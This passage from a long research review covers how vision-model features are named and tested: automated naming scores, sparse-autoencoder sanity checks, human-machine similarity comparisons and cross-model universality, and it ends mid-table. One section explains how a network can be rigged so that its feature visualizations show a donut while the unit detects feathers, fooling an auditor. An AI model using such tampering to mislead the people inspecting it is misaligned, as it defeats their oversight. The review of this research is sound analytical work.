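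MILAN's developers checked its phrases against descriptions that people had written. That check is only as good as the people, whose confidence in their own descriptions is a poor guide to quality. A more direct check is whether someone can predict the activations from the name alone. Bills and colleagues introduced this test for language models in 2023, with a language model in place of the person. In September 2026, Chiaburu and colleagues adapted it to vision, in five steps:

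1. They trained sparse autoencoders on the patch activations of three vision models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer.
2. They divided each photograph into a grid of 16 squares, and a captioning model described the texture, shapes and colours in each square.
3. For each feature, they took the ten photographs with the highest average activation. A language model received the captions and activations for five of them, with the activations converted to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and wrote one sentence about what the high-activation squares had in common.
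4. The language model then received this sentence and the captions for ten other photographs, of which five were the rest of the top ten and five were random. It predicted the activation of all 160 squares.
5. The feature's score was the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

The correlation is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the true activations, and 0 if the two are unrelated. It ignores scale, so if the true activations are 1, 1, 5 and 5, predictions of 0, 0, 9 and 9 have a correlation of 1.

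For one feature, from an autoencoder trained on DINOv2's activations for bird photographs, the language model wrote that it responds to green vegetation such as leaves, grass and plants. The predictions from this description had a correlation of 0.76 with the true activations. Most features did much worse. Across 27 combinations of three kinds of autoencoder, the three vision models and three image collections, the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The scores reflect something real, because shuffling the captions in one combination lowered the average from 0.35 to −0.01. In the same combination, the autoencoder's features scored higher than single units, which averaged 0.28.

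A feature can get a low score without being obscure. Captions leave out much of what is in an image, and mistakes in captioning, describing or predicting all lower the score. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of a low score is due to the feature itself.

### Whether the scores track what people understand

To test whether the score agrees with people's judgement, the researchers gave 16 people a similar task for two features, one for leafless branches and one for water. Participants looked at five photographs with each square marked as low, medium or high activation, and described what the feature responded to. They then marked the squares of ten new photographs themselves. The language model and the participants tended to predict well on the same photographs, with a correlation of 0.62.

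This is weak support for the score. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true agreement could be slight or very strong. The correlation is also across 14 photographs, not 14 features (the researchers set aside six photographs in which the feature was absent). With only two features, it can't show that people find high-scoring features easier to understand. The researchers also dropped some of the original 21 participants because their descriptions of both features were vague or missing, and these were probably the people who had understood least.

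The study also shows that people may name a feature correctly but find it harder to predict how strongly it will activate. Most participants identified the branches and the water, but their average scores for predicting each square's activation were 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, against 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model.

Researchers often judge autoencoders by measures that involve no names, such as how well they rebuild the activations, how sparse the code is, how much the directions overlap, or how similar a feature's activating images are. Chiaburu and colleagues compared seven measures, including their own, across the 27 combinations. Only three of the 21 pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and two of those went in the opposite direction from what theory predicts. Neither the naming score nor the image-similarity measure was closely related to any of the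 others. The autoencoder with the average naming score of 0.02 accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes four other automatic measures, including how clear a feature's common theme is and whether the feature has several themes. Its user studies compare three of the four with people's judgements.

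The automatic score with the most human data behind it uses no words. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participant in the forced-choice task with software that rates how alike two images look. For each query image, the software calculates the average similarity to the strong reference images and subtracts the average similarity to the weak ones. The more the strong query's result exceeds the weak query's, the higher the estimated probability of a correct choice. A unit's score is the average of this probability over 20 trials.

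These scores correlated at 0.80 with people's results on the 767 units from the 2023 experiments, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. Zimmermann and colleagues then used the software to predict the easiest and hardest untested units in two image classifiers, and tests with 236 new participants confirmed the predictions. They also scored more than 70 million units in 835 vision models and found that models that classify images better tend to have less interpretable units.

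That is much more evidence than the experiments with people provide on whether capable models are harder to understand, since one of those experiments covered nine models and the other six. But the software can succeed by elimination, just as the participants could, and it tests only single units on their most extreme images. The score measures how easy a unit is to match. A unit can get a high score even if nobody knows what its images have in common, so the score can't show whether a name is true.

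### Names that fit only the strongest responses

A name may be too narrow if it is based on the images that produce a feature's strongest responses. Suppose a feature responds to round orange things, at strength 10 for basketballs and 5 for pumpkins. The ten photographs with the strongest responses all show basketballs, so a language model names the feature "basketball". If the test consists of 50 squares with basketballs and 50 with nothing relevant, predictions based on this name have a correlation of 1 with the feature's actual responses. Adding 25 squares with pumpkins lowers the correlation only to 0.91, even though the predictions for them are all wrongly zero.

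The usual test, which uses top images and random ones, can therefore miss the error entirely. A high correlation doesn't rule the error out even when the test includes the middle of the range. Such an error is a real possibility, because people were bad at predicting single units once Zimmermann and colleagues moved from the most extreme images to the 99th percentile.

Moderate responses are usually far more common than extreme ones, and a user who wants to know why a model misread a particular photograph will often be dealing with a moderate one. Someone could still defend names based on strong responses, because a feature with an activation of 10 contributes twice as much to the autoencoder's reconstruction as one with an activation of 5.

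The description "green vegetation" didn't fit all the evidence it came from. One of the captions given to the language model described a blue sky with white clouds, and the activation there was 6, as high as for a leaf and higher than for a patch of grass. The name may be too narrow, or the sky may have had nothing to do with the response.

### Names for something other than the cause

Because a vision transformer mixes information between patches, a feature can be active at one place in the image because of something at another. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) studied this in a version of CLIP in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*. They named one feature "despair". In one photograph, it was most active on a patch of bare floor, but they traced this activation back through the network to the pixels of spilled pills elsewhere. According to Han and colleagues, the feature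 is active only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. Another feature looked like a detector for open mouths, but it was active only when eyes and a nose were present too.

To test whether the traced regions cause the activation, the researchers started with a blank image and inserted patches of the original one by one. The activation recovered faster when they began with the patches the tracing ranked highest than with those where the feature was most active. They also searched the first 100 features in each layer for ones whose activity and cause were in different places. These were rare in the early layers but made up about 14% of those checked in layer 22. The figures are rough, because the count depends on the researchers' judgement and mostly blank images are unlike ordinary photographs. They still suggest that a method that names features by the squares where they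 are active, as Chiaburu and colleagues' does, will sometimes describe the wrong part of the picture.

Even when the right patches have been found, several names may fit them. "Despair" is one way to summarize pills and a frown, but "overdose" or "illness" would also do. Choosing between them requires new images that fit one name and not the others. Making images from a name also tests whether what it describes activates the feature or is only correlated with something that does, because the experimenter decides what goes into the picture.

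Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, did this for nerve cells in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. They studied 438 cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 205 in V4, a later area that responds to more complex patterns. For each cell, a language model wrote one description of what excites the cell and another of what suppresses it, based on captions of the 15 most and 15 least activating images out of 1.2 million. An image generator then produced new images from these descriptions.

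In V4, pictures drawn from descriptions of what excites a cell pushed 96.1% of cells above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, compared with about 10% for random photographs. Pictures drawn from descriptions of what suppresses a cell pushed 97.6% below the 5th percentile. In V1, the descriptions of what excites a cell worked about as well, but those of what suppresses it worked for only 56% of cells. Lad and colleagues suggest that some of what suppresses V1 cells may be too fine-grained to put into words.

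No monkey saw the new pictures. The responses come from "digital twins", neural networks trained to predict each cell's activity, so the test shows that the descriptions fit the cells only to the extent that the twins match the cells. The test also has two weaknesses that would carry over to image classifiers. First, an image generator asked for feathers will probably draw a whole bird, so the picture will again include other things that usually appear with feathers. Second, names that are too narrow pass easily. A detector for round orange things responds strongly to pictures of basketballs, so the name "basketballs" would pass.

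### Pictures that mislead

People also name features by looking at synthesized images, assuming that the image shows what the unit responds to in photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that the image can be completely unrelated to what the unit responds to in photographs. They modified InceptionV1 so that a unit responded to feathers in photographs, but its synthesized image showed a donut.

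The trick needs an existing donut detector *D*, an existing feather detector *F*, and an added classifier *E* that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesized image. That classifier was right 99.5% of the time, because synthesized images look nothing like photographs at any stage of their production. In simplified form, with *k* a large constant, the new unit *A* is:

B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

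A = B + C

With *k* = 100, a photograph of feathers with *F* = 8 and *D* = 0 gives *B* = 0 and *C* = 8, so *A* is 8. A photograph of a donut with *F* = 0 and *D* = 8 gives *B* = 0 and *C* = 0, so *A* is 0. During synthesis, *E* is 0, which keeps *C* at 0 and allows *D* to pass through, so the program draws a donut. After the researchers changed every unit in the last layer this way, the network's accuracy on photographs fell from 69.1% to 68.7%. Using a second method, they made the synthesized images for all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly identical without reducing its accuracy.

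Both methods require someone to tamper with the network, which is a concern if a company wants to hide something from an auditor but not in ordinary research. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also examined an unmodified InceptionV1. They synthesized images for units in its last layer, each of which stands for a known class, and compared the activations these images produced in earlier layers with those produced by photographs of the same class. Through the first two thirds of the network, the two sets of activations were about as dissimilar as those from photographs of different classes.

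A defender could answer that a drawing of a cat also differs from a photograph in its fine texture and still shows a cat. The researchers accept this for the earliest layers but not for the middle ones, which respond to parts of objects. But their test covers only the last layer of one network, and researchers mostly use these images to study the layers in between, where there is no known class to compare them with.

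Geirhos and colleagues also proved that even someone who knows exactly which images activate a unit most and least can't, in general, tell whether a new image's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum, just as knowing the highest and lowest points of a country doesn't tell you whether a particular town is in the hills. The proof covers neural networks and many simpler functions. But it shows only that correct prediction isn't guaranteed, because for any unit one can construct another with the same extremes and different behaviour in between. Such units may be rare in trained networks, and people who saw synthesized images did predict responses better than chance.

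The developers of feature visualization wrote in 2017 that the method would never be enough on its own, and recommended combining it with photographs. Geirhos and colleagues agree, and advise using synthesized images to come up with ideas, not to confirm them. They add that photographs are not a complete safeguard, because Nanfack and colleagues showed in 2024 that these can be manipulated too.

### Features that come from the method

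An accurate name can also reveal little about the network if the feature is an artefact of the autoencoder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested for such artefacts in artificial data, where they knew the true features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and added about 20 of them together to make each list of activations. They trained four designs of autoencoder on these lists, each with the correct number of features and level of sparsity.

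Of the four designs, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common, while the other three recovered almost none. When some features were much rarer than others, as is typical of real networks, TopK recovered 43% and the others only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. All four designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, so reconstruction quality did not indicate how many features each had recovered.

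This test is demanding, with 32 features per dimension, and its features are random directions that occur independently of each other, unlike real features. Korznikov and colleagues reply that a more realistic set-up would be harder, and they found the same ranking on a benchmark with correlated features. But these results don't show that TopK solves the problem. In Chiaburu and colleagues' vision experiments, TopK autoencoders had the lowest naming scores, though they kept a fifth of their features active at once and so were hardly sparse.

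For real networks nobody knows the right answer, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with handicapped ones. They worked with two language models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3, and not with vision models. In terms of the two equations for an autoencoder, one handicapped version had its directions (the matrix *D*) fixed at random values, and another could move them only slightly away from a random start. A third had random values in the matrix *W*, which determines what makes each feature active. If the usual scores detect real features, these versions should do much worse. The table gives the results for one design on Gemma 2:

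| Autoencoder | Reconstruction | Detecting a concept | Editing a fact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| *D* close to random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| *D* random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| *W* random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The second column shows how accurately a single feature detects a concept, such as positive sentiment; guessing would score 0.5. The third measures whether changing the features for Paris can switch the model's answer for the city's country to Japan while its answer for the language spoken there stays French.

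The researchers also scored the names. One language model described each feature from the texts that activated it most, and another used the description to judge which of 100 texts would activate it. Half of the texts activated the feature, at varying strengths. The judgements were right 90% of the time for the fully trained autoencoder and 87% for the one with *D* close to random.

This comparison is weaker evidence against names than it first appears. A name describes what makes a feature active, which depends on *W*, and in the version that scored 87%, *W* was still trained without restriction. With *W* random, only about 30% of features scored above 70%. Even so, surprisingly many features with random triggers got usable names, probably because a trained network gives similar inputs similar activations. The texts furthest along almost any direction therefore have something in common,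 which a language model can usually identify.

If "feature" means any pattern that some internal quantity responds to, then the pattern a random direction responds to is also a feature, and its name may be accurate. But the network may not use that direction, in which case the name would mislead a user who wants to know what the model relies on.

Korznikov and colleagues stress that they are criticizing the scores, not sparse autoencoders themselves. Their data give some support for training, since fully trained autoencoders were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, and at the other two tasks in about two thirds. Another possible defence is that features are meaningful in groups rather than individually. The researchers reply that training still gives an advantage of only 3 to 8 percentage points when the five best features for a concept are combined, and that people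 name and adjust features one at a time.

The evidence is thinner for vision models. The researchers compared trained and entirely random autoencoders on CLIP by looking at the images that activated their features. Some trained features in two of the four layers had a clearer theme, but many in the other two were ambiguous. Without scores, nobody can tell whether the gap between trained and random features is larger in vision than in language.

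### What a trustworthy name would have to survive

Suppose a user wants to rely on the name "green vegetation". A first test is to have people predict the feature's responses to new images from the whole range of activations, some with the name and some without it. Barez and colleagues define the usefulness of an explanation as the difference between the two groups:

usefulness = P(correct | with explanation) − P(correct | without explanation)

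If people make 80% of predictions correctly with the name and 70% without it, the name improves accuracy by 10 percentage points. Subtracting the 70% removes what people would get right anyway, for instance by always picking the main object. Barez and colleagues also propose measuring how much people's interpretations agree beyond chance, but people can agree on a wrong interpretation.

Researchers should then test the name against alternatives. If "outdoor background" predicts the responses equally well, mentioning plants doesn't improve the prediction. The most informative images are those for which the two names predict different responses, such as a potted fern in an office or a bird over open sea.

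The next step is to edit the images. If the feature responds to green vegetation, painting the leaves brown should lower its activation, and so should replacing the plants with a green wall. Covering the plants while leaving the sky untouched would show whether the sky was responsible for the activation of 6. Such edits give better evidence of what causes the activation than new photographs do, provided they change one thing at a time and still look natural.

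Finally, the feature should reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder from different random starting values, and its name should do clearly better than names for random directions in the same network. To show that the network uses the feature, researchers can also change its activation and see whether the output changes as they would expect from the name.

None of the studies described here put a name through all of these tests. Lad and colleagues came closest, using new pictures to test descriptions of both what excites and what suppresses a neuron, but they studied models of monkey neurons. Names for some features would probably fail however carefully people chose them, because ordinary language has no words for what those features respond to, though people can coin new ones.

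## Comparing machine features with human ones

A feature is easy to name if it matches a concept people already have. If a network has a feature that responds to every animal and nothing else, the word "animal" describes it completely, and anyone who knows the word can predict the feature's responses. How many features can be named this way depends on whether machines and people divide the visible world into similar categories. Where the categories differ, people have to learn an unfamiliar concept before a name is useful.

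### Comparing tables of similarities

Researchers can check whether the same things count as similar for a network and a person, although nobody can match the network's units to parts of the person's mind. The usual method is representational similarity analysis. Researchers make a table of how similar the network's activations are for every pair of images in a set. They make a second table from people's similarity judgements or recordings of brain activity, then calculate the correlation between the two. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, found a moderate correlation of 0.55 between people and VGG-16, an older image classifier.

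We can't tell from a single number like this which properties the two systems have in common. Given two photographs of ripe tomatoes and two of cucumbers, a system that responds only to colour puts the tomatoes together and the cucumbers together, and so does a system that responds only to shape. Their tables are identical, although they share no features. Adding a photograph of a green tomato would distinguish them, because the first system would group it with the cucumbers and the second with the tomatoes.

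In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues challenge a large body of research that presents neural networks as the best models of human vision. They argue that a network can predict human responses well without working as human vision does. They repeat another team's comparison with a digital clock, which predicts the time on a mechanical clock perfectly but works on different principles. The usual image sets make it hard to tell which property a network relies on, because things of one kind, such as faces, tend to share shape, colour and texture. Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict behaviour and brain activity, averages over all conditions, even where the original experimenters deliberately varied one property. Bowers and colleagues want experiments that change one property at a time, and they write that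 current networks explain almost no findings from psychology.

These objections are to the claim that networks work like human vision, but understanding a feature requires less than that. People could understand a feature that responded to exactly the images they call animals, however strangely the network computed it. A difference in mechanism is therefore not much of a worry here. The greater worry is that two features can agree on every image in a collection and still differ on the next one.

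### Dimensions from the odd one out

Mahner and colleagues investigated what explained the 0.55, using the task of picking the odd one out of three images. They had 4.7 million human choices, covering 1,854 objects. For VGG-16, they calculated choices from 24,102 photographs of the same objects. They measured how similar two images were by multiplying their activations in the second-to-last layer unit by unit and adding up the products. The image outside the most similar pair was the odd one out. They did this for 20 million sets of three.

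A program then gave each object a short list of numbers, one per dimension, and adjusted the numbers until similarities calculated from the lists predicted the choices well. No number could be negative and most had to be close to zero, so each dimension resembles a property that some objects have to varying degrees and most lack. Nobody specified these properties in advance. The program found 68 dimensions in people's choices and 70 in the network's.

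An invented example shows how such lists lead to choices. Suppose a person's choices yield these numbers:

| Object | Food | Vehicle | Red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| strawberry | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| loaf of bread | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| fire engine | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Multiplying and adding gives a similarity of 4 for the strawberry and the loaf, 1 for the strawberry and the fire engine, and 0 for the loaf and the fire engine, so the fire engine is the odd one out. Suppose a network has the same three dimensions, but each 2 is lowered to 1 and each 1 for red is raised to 3. The strawberry and the fire engine now have a similarity of 9, and the loaf is the odd one out. The two systems give different answers even though they have the same features.

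Two raters judged whether each dimension found in people and in the neural network VGG-16 was semantic (about what kind of thing an object is), visual, or a mixture. Semantic dimensions clearly dominated in people, while visual and mixed ones had much more weight in VGG-16. Four other networks showed the same visual bias, though it was weaker in CLIP, which also learns from text. The raters found VGG-16's dimensions less interpretable overall. However, the percentages rated unclear work out to only six of 70 for the network and five of 68 for people, so most of the network's dimensions made some sense to a human observer.

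The researchers tested whether the labels were right with heatmaps, with synthesized images, and by editing the colour, shape and background of photographs, and the results largely fitted the labels. Then they paired each human dimension with the network dimension that correlated with it most. The best pairs correlated at about 0.80, and the rest were lower. The researchers also looked at images that scored high on one member of a pair and low on the other. The network's "animal" dimension was very weak for some animals and strong for cages, mesh and various natural objects. A dimension for string also included things that were not string-like, perhaps because they were thin and curvy. The earlier tests, which are commonly used, had not exposed either mismatch. So a feature may look like a familiar concept but differ from it, and people are least likely to notice the difference when the resemblance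 is close.

One could object that the task favours meaning over appearance. People use their knowledge of what a cage is for when they judge similarity, whereas a classifier learns only from photographs and labels. Mahner and colleagues accept that people may *recognize* objects mostly by visual means. If so, some of the contrast is between visual perception and knowledge rather than between humans and machines. That would explain the different weights better than it would explain why an animal dimension hardly responds to some animals.

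### Images that match only for the network

Tests on ordinary photographs don't show how a feature responds to other kinds of image. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) explored this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, using the idea of metamers from the study of colour. Metamers are lights that contain different wavelengths but look identical to people because they have the same effect on the eye. A *model* metamer is an image that differs from a photograph but produces the same activations at some stage of a network.

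Suppose an image has four pixels, with brightnesses 9, 1, 4 and 6, and one stage of a network adds the first two and the last two, giving 10 and 10. An image with brightnesses 5, 5, 10 and 0 gives the same sums. Later stages receive only these sums, so the differences between the two images cannot affect the network's output. If people ignored the same differences, they would still recognize in the second image whatever the first one showed.

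To make a metamer, Feather and colleagues recorded a photograph's activations at one stage of a network, then altered random noise step by step to match them. Feature visualization also alters noise this way, but to drive one activation as high as possible. They kept a metamer only if the match was far closer than for random pairs of images and the network put both images in the same class. Participants saw either photographs or metamers and chose among 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The researchers did not test whether people could tell a metamer from its photograph, because people can notice differences that don't matter for identifying an object.

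They tested five standard classifiers with 22 participants and five more, trained on larger collections, with 21. For all ten, people got worse at recognizing the metamers with each successive stage and were near chance at the latest stages, while the networks classified the metamers as accurately as they did photographs. Many of the late-stage metamers looked like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did networks trained to rely less on texture. People had the same trouble with sounds made from two speech-recognition networks.

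This is strong evidence that the later features of these networks don't coincide with human concepts over all possible images, but weaker evidence about photographs. The original photograph also produces the required activations, and a search that starts from noise tends to end at something noisy. Cameras don't produce such pictures, so a person might predict a feature's response to every photograph she sees and still find the metamers meaningless. When the researchers penalized jagged detail during the search, people recognized more of the metamers from one network, though still far fewer than natural images. The search's starting point and constraints therefore affect how bad the mismatch looks, but they don't account for all of it.

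Adversarial training helped more. It adds training images with tiny changes that people can't see but that are designed to make the network err. This made metamers easier to recognize in every vision model the researchers tried, whereas training with random changes of the same size did not. Late metamers were still harder to recognize than photographs. Among 25 adversarially trained models, a model's resistance to such changes was not significantly related to how recognizable its metamers were (a correlation of 0.31). This does not support the obvious explanation that a network that withstands the changes sees more as people do. In Neuroscience News' *Neural Networks' Unique Perceptions*, Feather says of the training that "we don't really know why it has that effect".

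Other networks also mostly failed to recognize the metamers, and the metamers that were easier for them were also easier for people. Much of the difference between a network and human observers is therefore specific to that network.

### Whether different systems converge

This counts against a widespread expectation that different systems will learn the same features. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues proposed that analogous features, and analogous circuits connecting them, form across models and tasks. They named this universality and called the claim speculative. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, according to which models' representations become more alike as the models grow, even between models of images and models of text.

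Neither idea implies that the common features will be human ones, but the natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, comes closer. In a container of gas, for example, almost all the detail of the molecules' motion is lost a short distance away, and temperature, pressure and a few other quantities can summarize what remains. Those quantities are useful to any mind or machine trying to predict the gas from outside. If the rest of the world is like this, people and networks that learn from it should settle on many of the same concepts.

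A related idea in philosophy is that of natural kinds, categories that exist independently of human goals. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, points out that if networks developed our concepts, this would suggest that those concepts arise from solving hard prediction problems, without any innate human ability to identify natural kinds. He reviews the evidence and concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones.

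The largest recent test is from May 2026. Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, took 162 vision models and 22,248 photographs. From each model's table of similarities they extracted 50 dimensions, again without negative numbers, which made 8,100 in all. They then matched the dimensions of every two models one to one and measured how well each matched pair agreed:

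agreement = (w · w′)² / (|w|² |w′|²)

Here *w* and *w′* list how strongly each photograph scores on the two dimensions. The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results, and |w|² is *w* · *w*. With three photographs, the lists (2, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 0) have an agreement of 1, the maximum, while (2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) have an agreement of 0.5. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its partners in the other 161 models, after a correction for chance.

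The universality scores ran from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs on the same model typically agreed at 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimension scored well below what the method could have shown. Crowd workers labelled 1,059 of the dimensions as semantic, visual, both or neither. They labelled 78% of the least universal dimensions "neither", meaning that they saw no clear pattern, but only 4% of the most universal, of which 80% were semantic or both. People could therefore nearly always tell roughly what the most widely shared dimensions represented.

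That result favours convergence more than any other in these studies, but there are two other ways to read it. Some of the dimensions that neither recur nor make sense may be accidents of the extraction, like the artefacts that sparse autoencoders can produce. The researchers chose their settings for stability, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The models may also agree because people supplied their training data. Even networks that learn without labels mostly learn from photographs that people chose to take. The researchers also note that their collection leans towards systems for tasks that people find useful.

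Twenty-five of the networks had the same design and training images but learned different tasks, from removing noise to classifying objects. Universality was low in all of them but highest in those trained to classify objects or scenes. Convergence on semantic features may therefore depend on training networks to sort things into categories, which people chose. Mahner and colleagues stress that no single design choice explains universality across their collection. Some of their comparisons included too few networks to support firm conclusions. Among ten networks trained without labels, for example, one family of methods had much higher universality, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

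The results give less support to the idea that models become more alike as they grow. A model's average universality had practically no correlation with its number of weights (0.08) or its accuracy on ImageNet (−0.04). This doesn't refute the Platonic hypothesis, because a large model that resembled other large models but not the small ones would have low average universality. Other researchers have questioned the hypothesis more directly. Colin and colleagues cite 2026 work by Gröger and colleagues as evidence that models largely share fine-grained similarities, and they add that the coarse structure differs from model to model.

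*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness when comparing models with people. The researchers asked people to pick the odd one out of three images, at several levels of abstraction. When the images came from broadly different categories, a standard vision transformer agreed with the majority choice only 36% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. The best of the untreated models reached 57%. The standard transformer represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits, apparently because of texture, colour or background.

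Models share semantic dimensions that people can recognize one at a time, but they group things very differently from people. Someone who recognizes these features may therefore still be far from knowing how a network sorts what it is shown. A network can have a feature for food and still group a strawberry with a fire engine, because it gives food little weight next to redness. In the 162-model study, a dimension's universality was almost unrelated to how much it contributed to the model's similarity table, so the unfamiliar dimensions matter as much to the model's groupings as the familiar ones. The more universal half of each model's dimensions predicted 42% of human choices, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. Muttenthaler and colleagues put the ceiling for such judgements at about 67%, because people often disagree with each other.

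### Olah's conjecture about stronger systems

Olah has also suggested how the ease of understanding models might change as they improve. Hubinger (2019) describes this conjecture in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* and warns that the account is his own interpretation. The simplest models are easy to understand, since a linear regression is just a list of weights on known quantities. Models of middling strength are harder, because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused approximations. As capacity grows, the concepts become crisper and the models become easier to understand, until they are about as good as people. After that, the concepts stay crisp but become increasingly alien, and the models become harder to understand again. Olah's evidence for the rise in the middle was that InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than AlexNet, a weaker network.

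Hubinger suspects that the final fall in interpretability depends on the overseer, because one with AI assistance might continue to understand concepts that an unaided person could not.

Later experiments don't show the rise continuing. Zimmermann and colleagues found no network more interpretable than InceptionV1 and saw hints that the newest ones were harder to interpret. When they later used software to score interpretability, better classifiers tended to score lower. These results seem to contradict the conjecture, unless image classifiers passed human ability soon after InceptionV1, in which case this could be the final fall. In the last ImageNet competition, in 2017, 29 of 38 teams were right more than 95% of the time, which Bowers and colleagues describe as matching or surpassing people. These networks were still well behind people by other standards, such as coping with unfamiliar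 kinds of image.

If one can place "human level" wherever the curve turns, then a rise, a plateau and a fall all fit the conjecture, so none of them counts as evidence against it. A fair test would fix the human level beforehand and use directions instead of single units.

The claim that the later concepts are crisp but alien is easier to test. If a concept is crisp and useful, several strong models should learn it, and if it is alien, people should see no pattern in it. In the 162-model study, people labelled 4% of the highly universal dimensions "neither", which gives a rough count of such concepts. That study's vision models therefore show little sign of shared alien concepts. However, the method would miss many of them, because it describes each model with just 50 dimensions and, according to Mahner and colleagues, can't recover features in superposition. Most of these models are also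 no better than people at seeing in general, so the conjecture may not apply to them yet.

### Training on human judgements

If human-like groupings make features easier to understand, developers could train models to have such groupings. Two short 2026 papers by Colin, Oliver and Serre appear to conflict on whether this would help.

In one of them, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, compared DINOv2 with a version that other researchers had trained further on NIGHTS, a collection of human judgements about fine-grained similarity. They included DINOv3 as another comparison. The 119 participants did the clicking task from the six-model study. All figures are percentages, and the last column is the median score for the clicks:

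| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet | Agreement with NIGHTS | Clicking score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 | 84 | 86.8 | 71.2 |
| DINOv3 | 83.9 | 87.8 | 78.1 |
| DINOv2, trained on NIGHTS | 77 | 95.5 | 86.8 |

The version trained on human judgements was significantly easier to understand than either of the others. In the other paper, Colin and colleagues compared six models and found that a model's agreement with NIGHTS did not predict its clicking score; the correlation was negative (−0.41) and far from significant. Models that agreed more with coarse human judgements did score higher, as in their larger study.

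The two results are compatible. The six models' agreement with NIGHTS ranged only from 83.5% to 87.8%, which left little variation to correlate with the clicking scores. The extra training raised agreement by almost nine points, to a level that none of the six had reached. It also changed one model without altering its design, whereas the six differ in many ways that could hide an effect.

It is less clear what the extra training shows about human judgements. Colin and colleagues observed that the retrained model's features looked less rich and were confined to smaller areas, which makes them easier to click on. The score may therefore have risen because the features became more local rather than because they came closer to human concepts. The study did not include a version of DINOv2 trained on the same images with scrambled judgements, which would help to separate these explanations. The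 researchers also did not report whether the retrained model agreed better with people's coarse judgements, which would connect the two papers.

Training on NIGHTS also lowered DINOv2's accuracy by seven points. In the six-model paper, the supervised ViT-B had a clicking score of 86% and an accuracy of 78.9%. The participants were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the training made DINOv2 about as easy to understand and about as accurate as an ordinary supervised classifier.

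AligNet, a method developed by Muttenthaler and colleagues, might avoid this drawback. They first adjusted one large model, the teacher, until it imitated human odd-one-out choices nearly as well as disagreements among people allow. To get around the shortage of human data, they then trained other models on the teacher's choices for large numbers of new image triplets. On the coarse judgements, the original models had agreed with people 36 to 57% of the time, and the trained models reached 66 to 69%. Individual people agree with one another only 62% of the time, but the models could exceed that rate because they were scored against the majority choice. In the trained models, lizards moved away from the plants and towards other animals. The gains were smaller for finer distinctions.

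Performance mostly improved as well. When a model had to learn new classes from one labelled example each, AligNet training helped in 32 of 40 cases, and every model became more accurate on a set of photographs chosen because networks tend to get them wrong. Training on human judgements therefore does not always reduce accuracy. The effect may depend on whether the judgements concern broad categories or fine visual detail.

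Muttenthaler and colleagues write that their approach could lead to more interpretable systems, but their experiments measure agreement and performance, not whether people understand single features better. A model could sort animals from plants as people do while relying on many features that each mean nothing to a person. The team has released the trained models, so other researchers could run the clicking task on the same network before and after AligNet training. Asking people to describe the features as well would help show whether they had become easier to understand or only easier to point to.

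## Features people cannot see, and whether they are real

Human judgements can only steer a network towards patterns that people notice. Networks also learn patterns that people miss even when they study the image closely, and some of these predict the correct answer in photographs new to the network. People cannot check such a feature by looking for it, and it could be a property of the things photographed or a by-product of the camera, the choice of images or the network's own calculations.

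### Useful features that tiny changes can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave this idea an exact form. They wanted to explain why networks fall for adversarial examples, the imperceptibly altered images used in adversarial training. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. Suppose there are two classes, and the label *y* is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A feature is ρ-useful if

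E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, where ρ > 0

E stands for the average over the data, so a useful feature tends to be positive for cats and negative for dogs. It is also γ-robustly useful if it keeps this tendency after the most damaging change that the rules permit:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, where γ > 0

Here δ is one of a set of permitted changes to the pixels, which researchers usually keep too small for people to notice. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but does not meet the second for any γ of zero or more.

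In an invented example, a program takes two independent measurements from each photograph, one of the shape of the ears and one of some fine texture:

| | Ear shape | Fine texture |
| --- | --- | --- |
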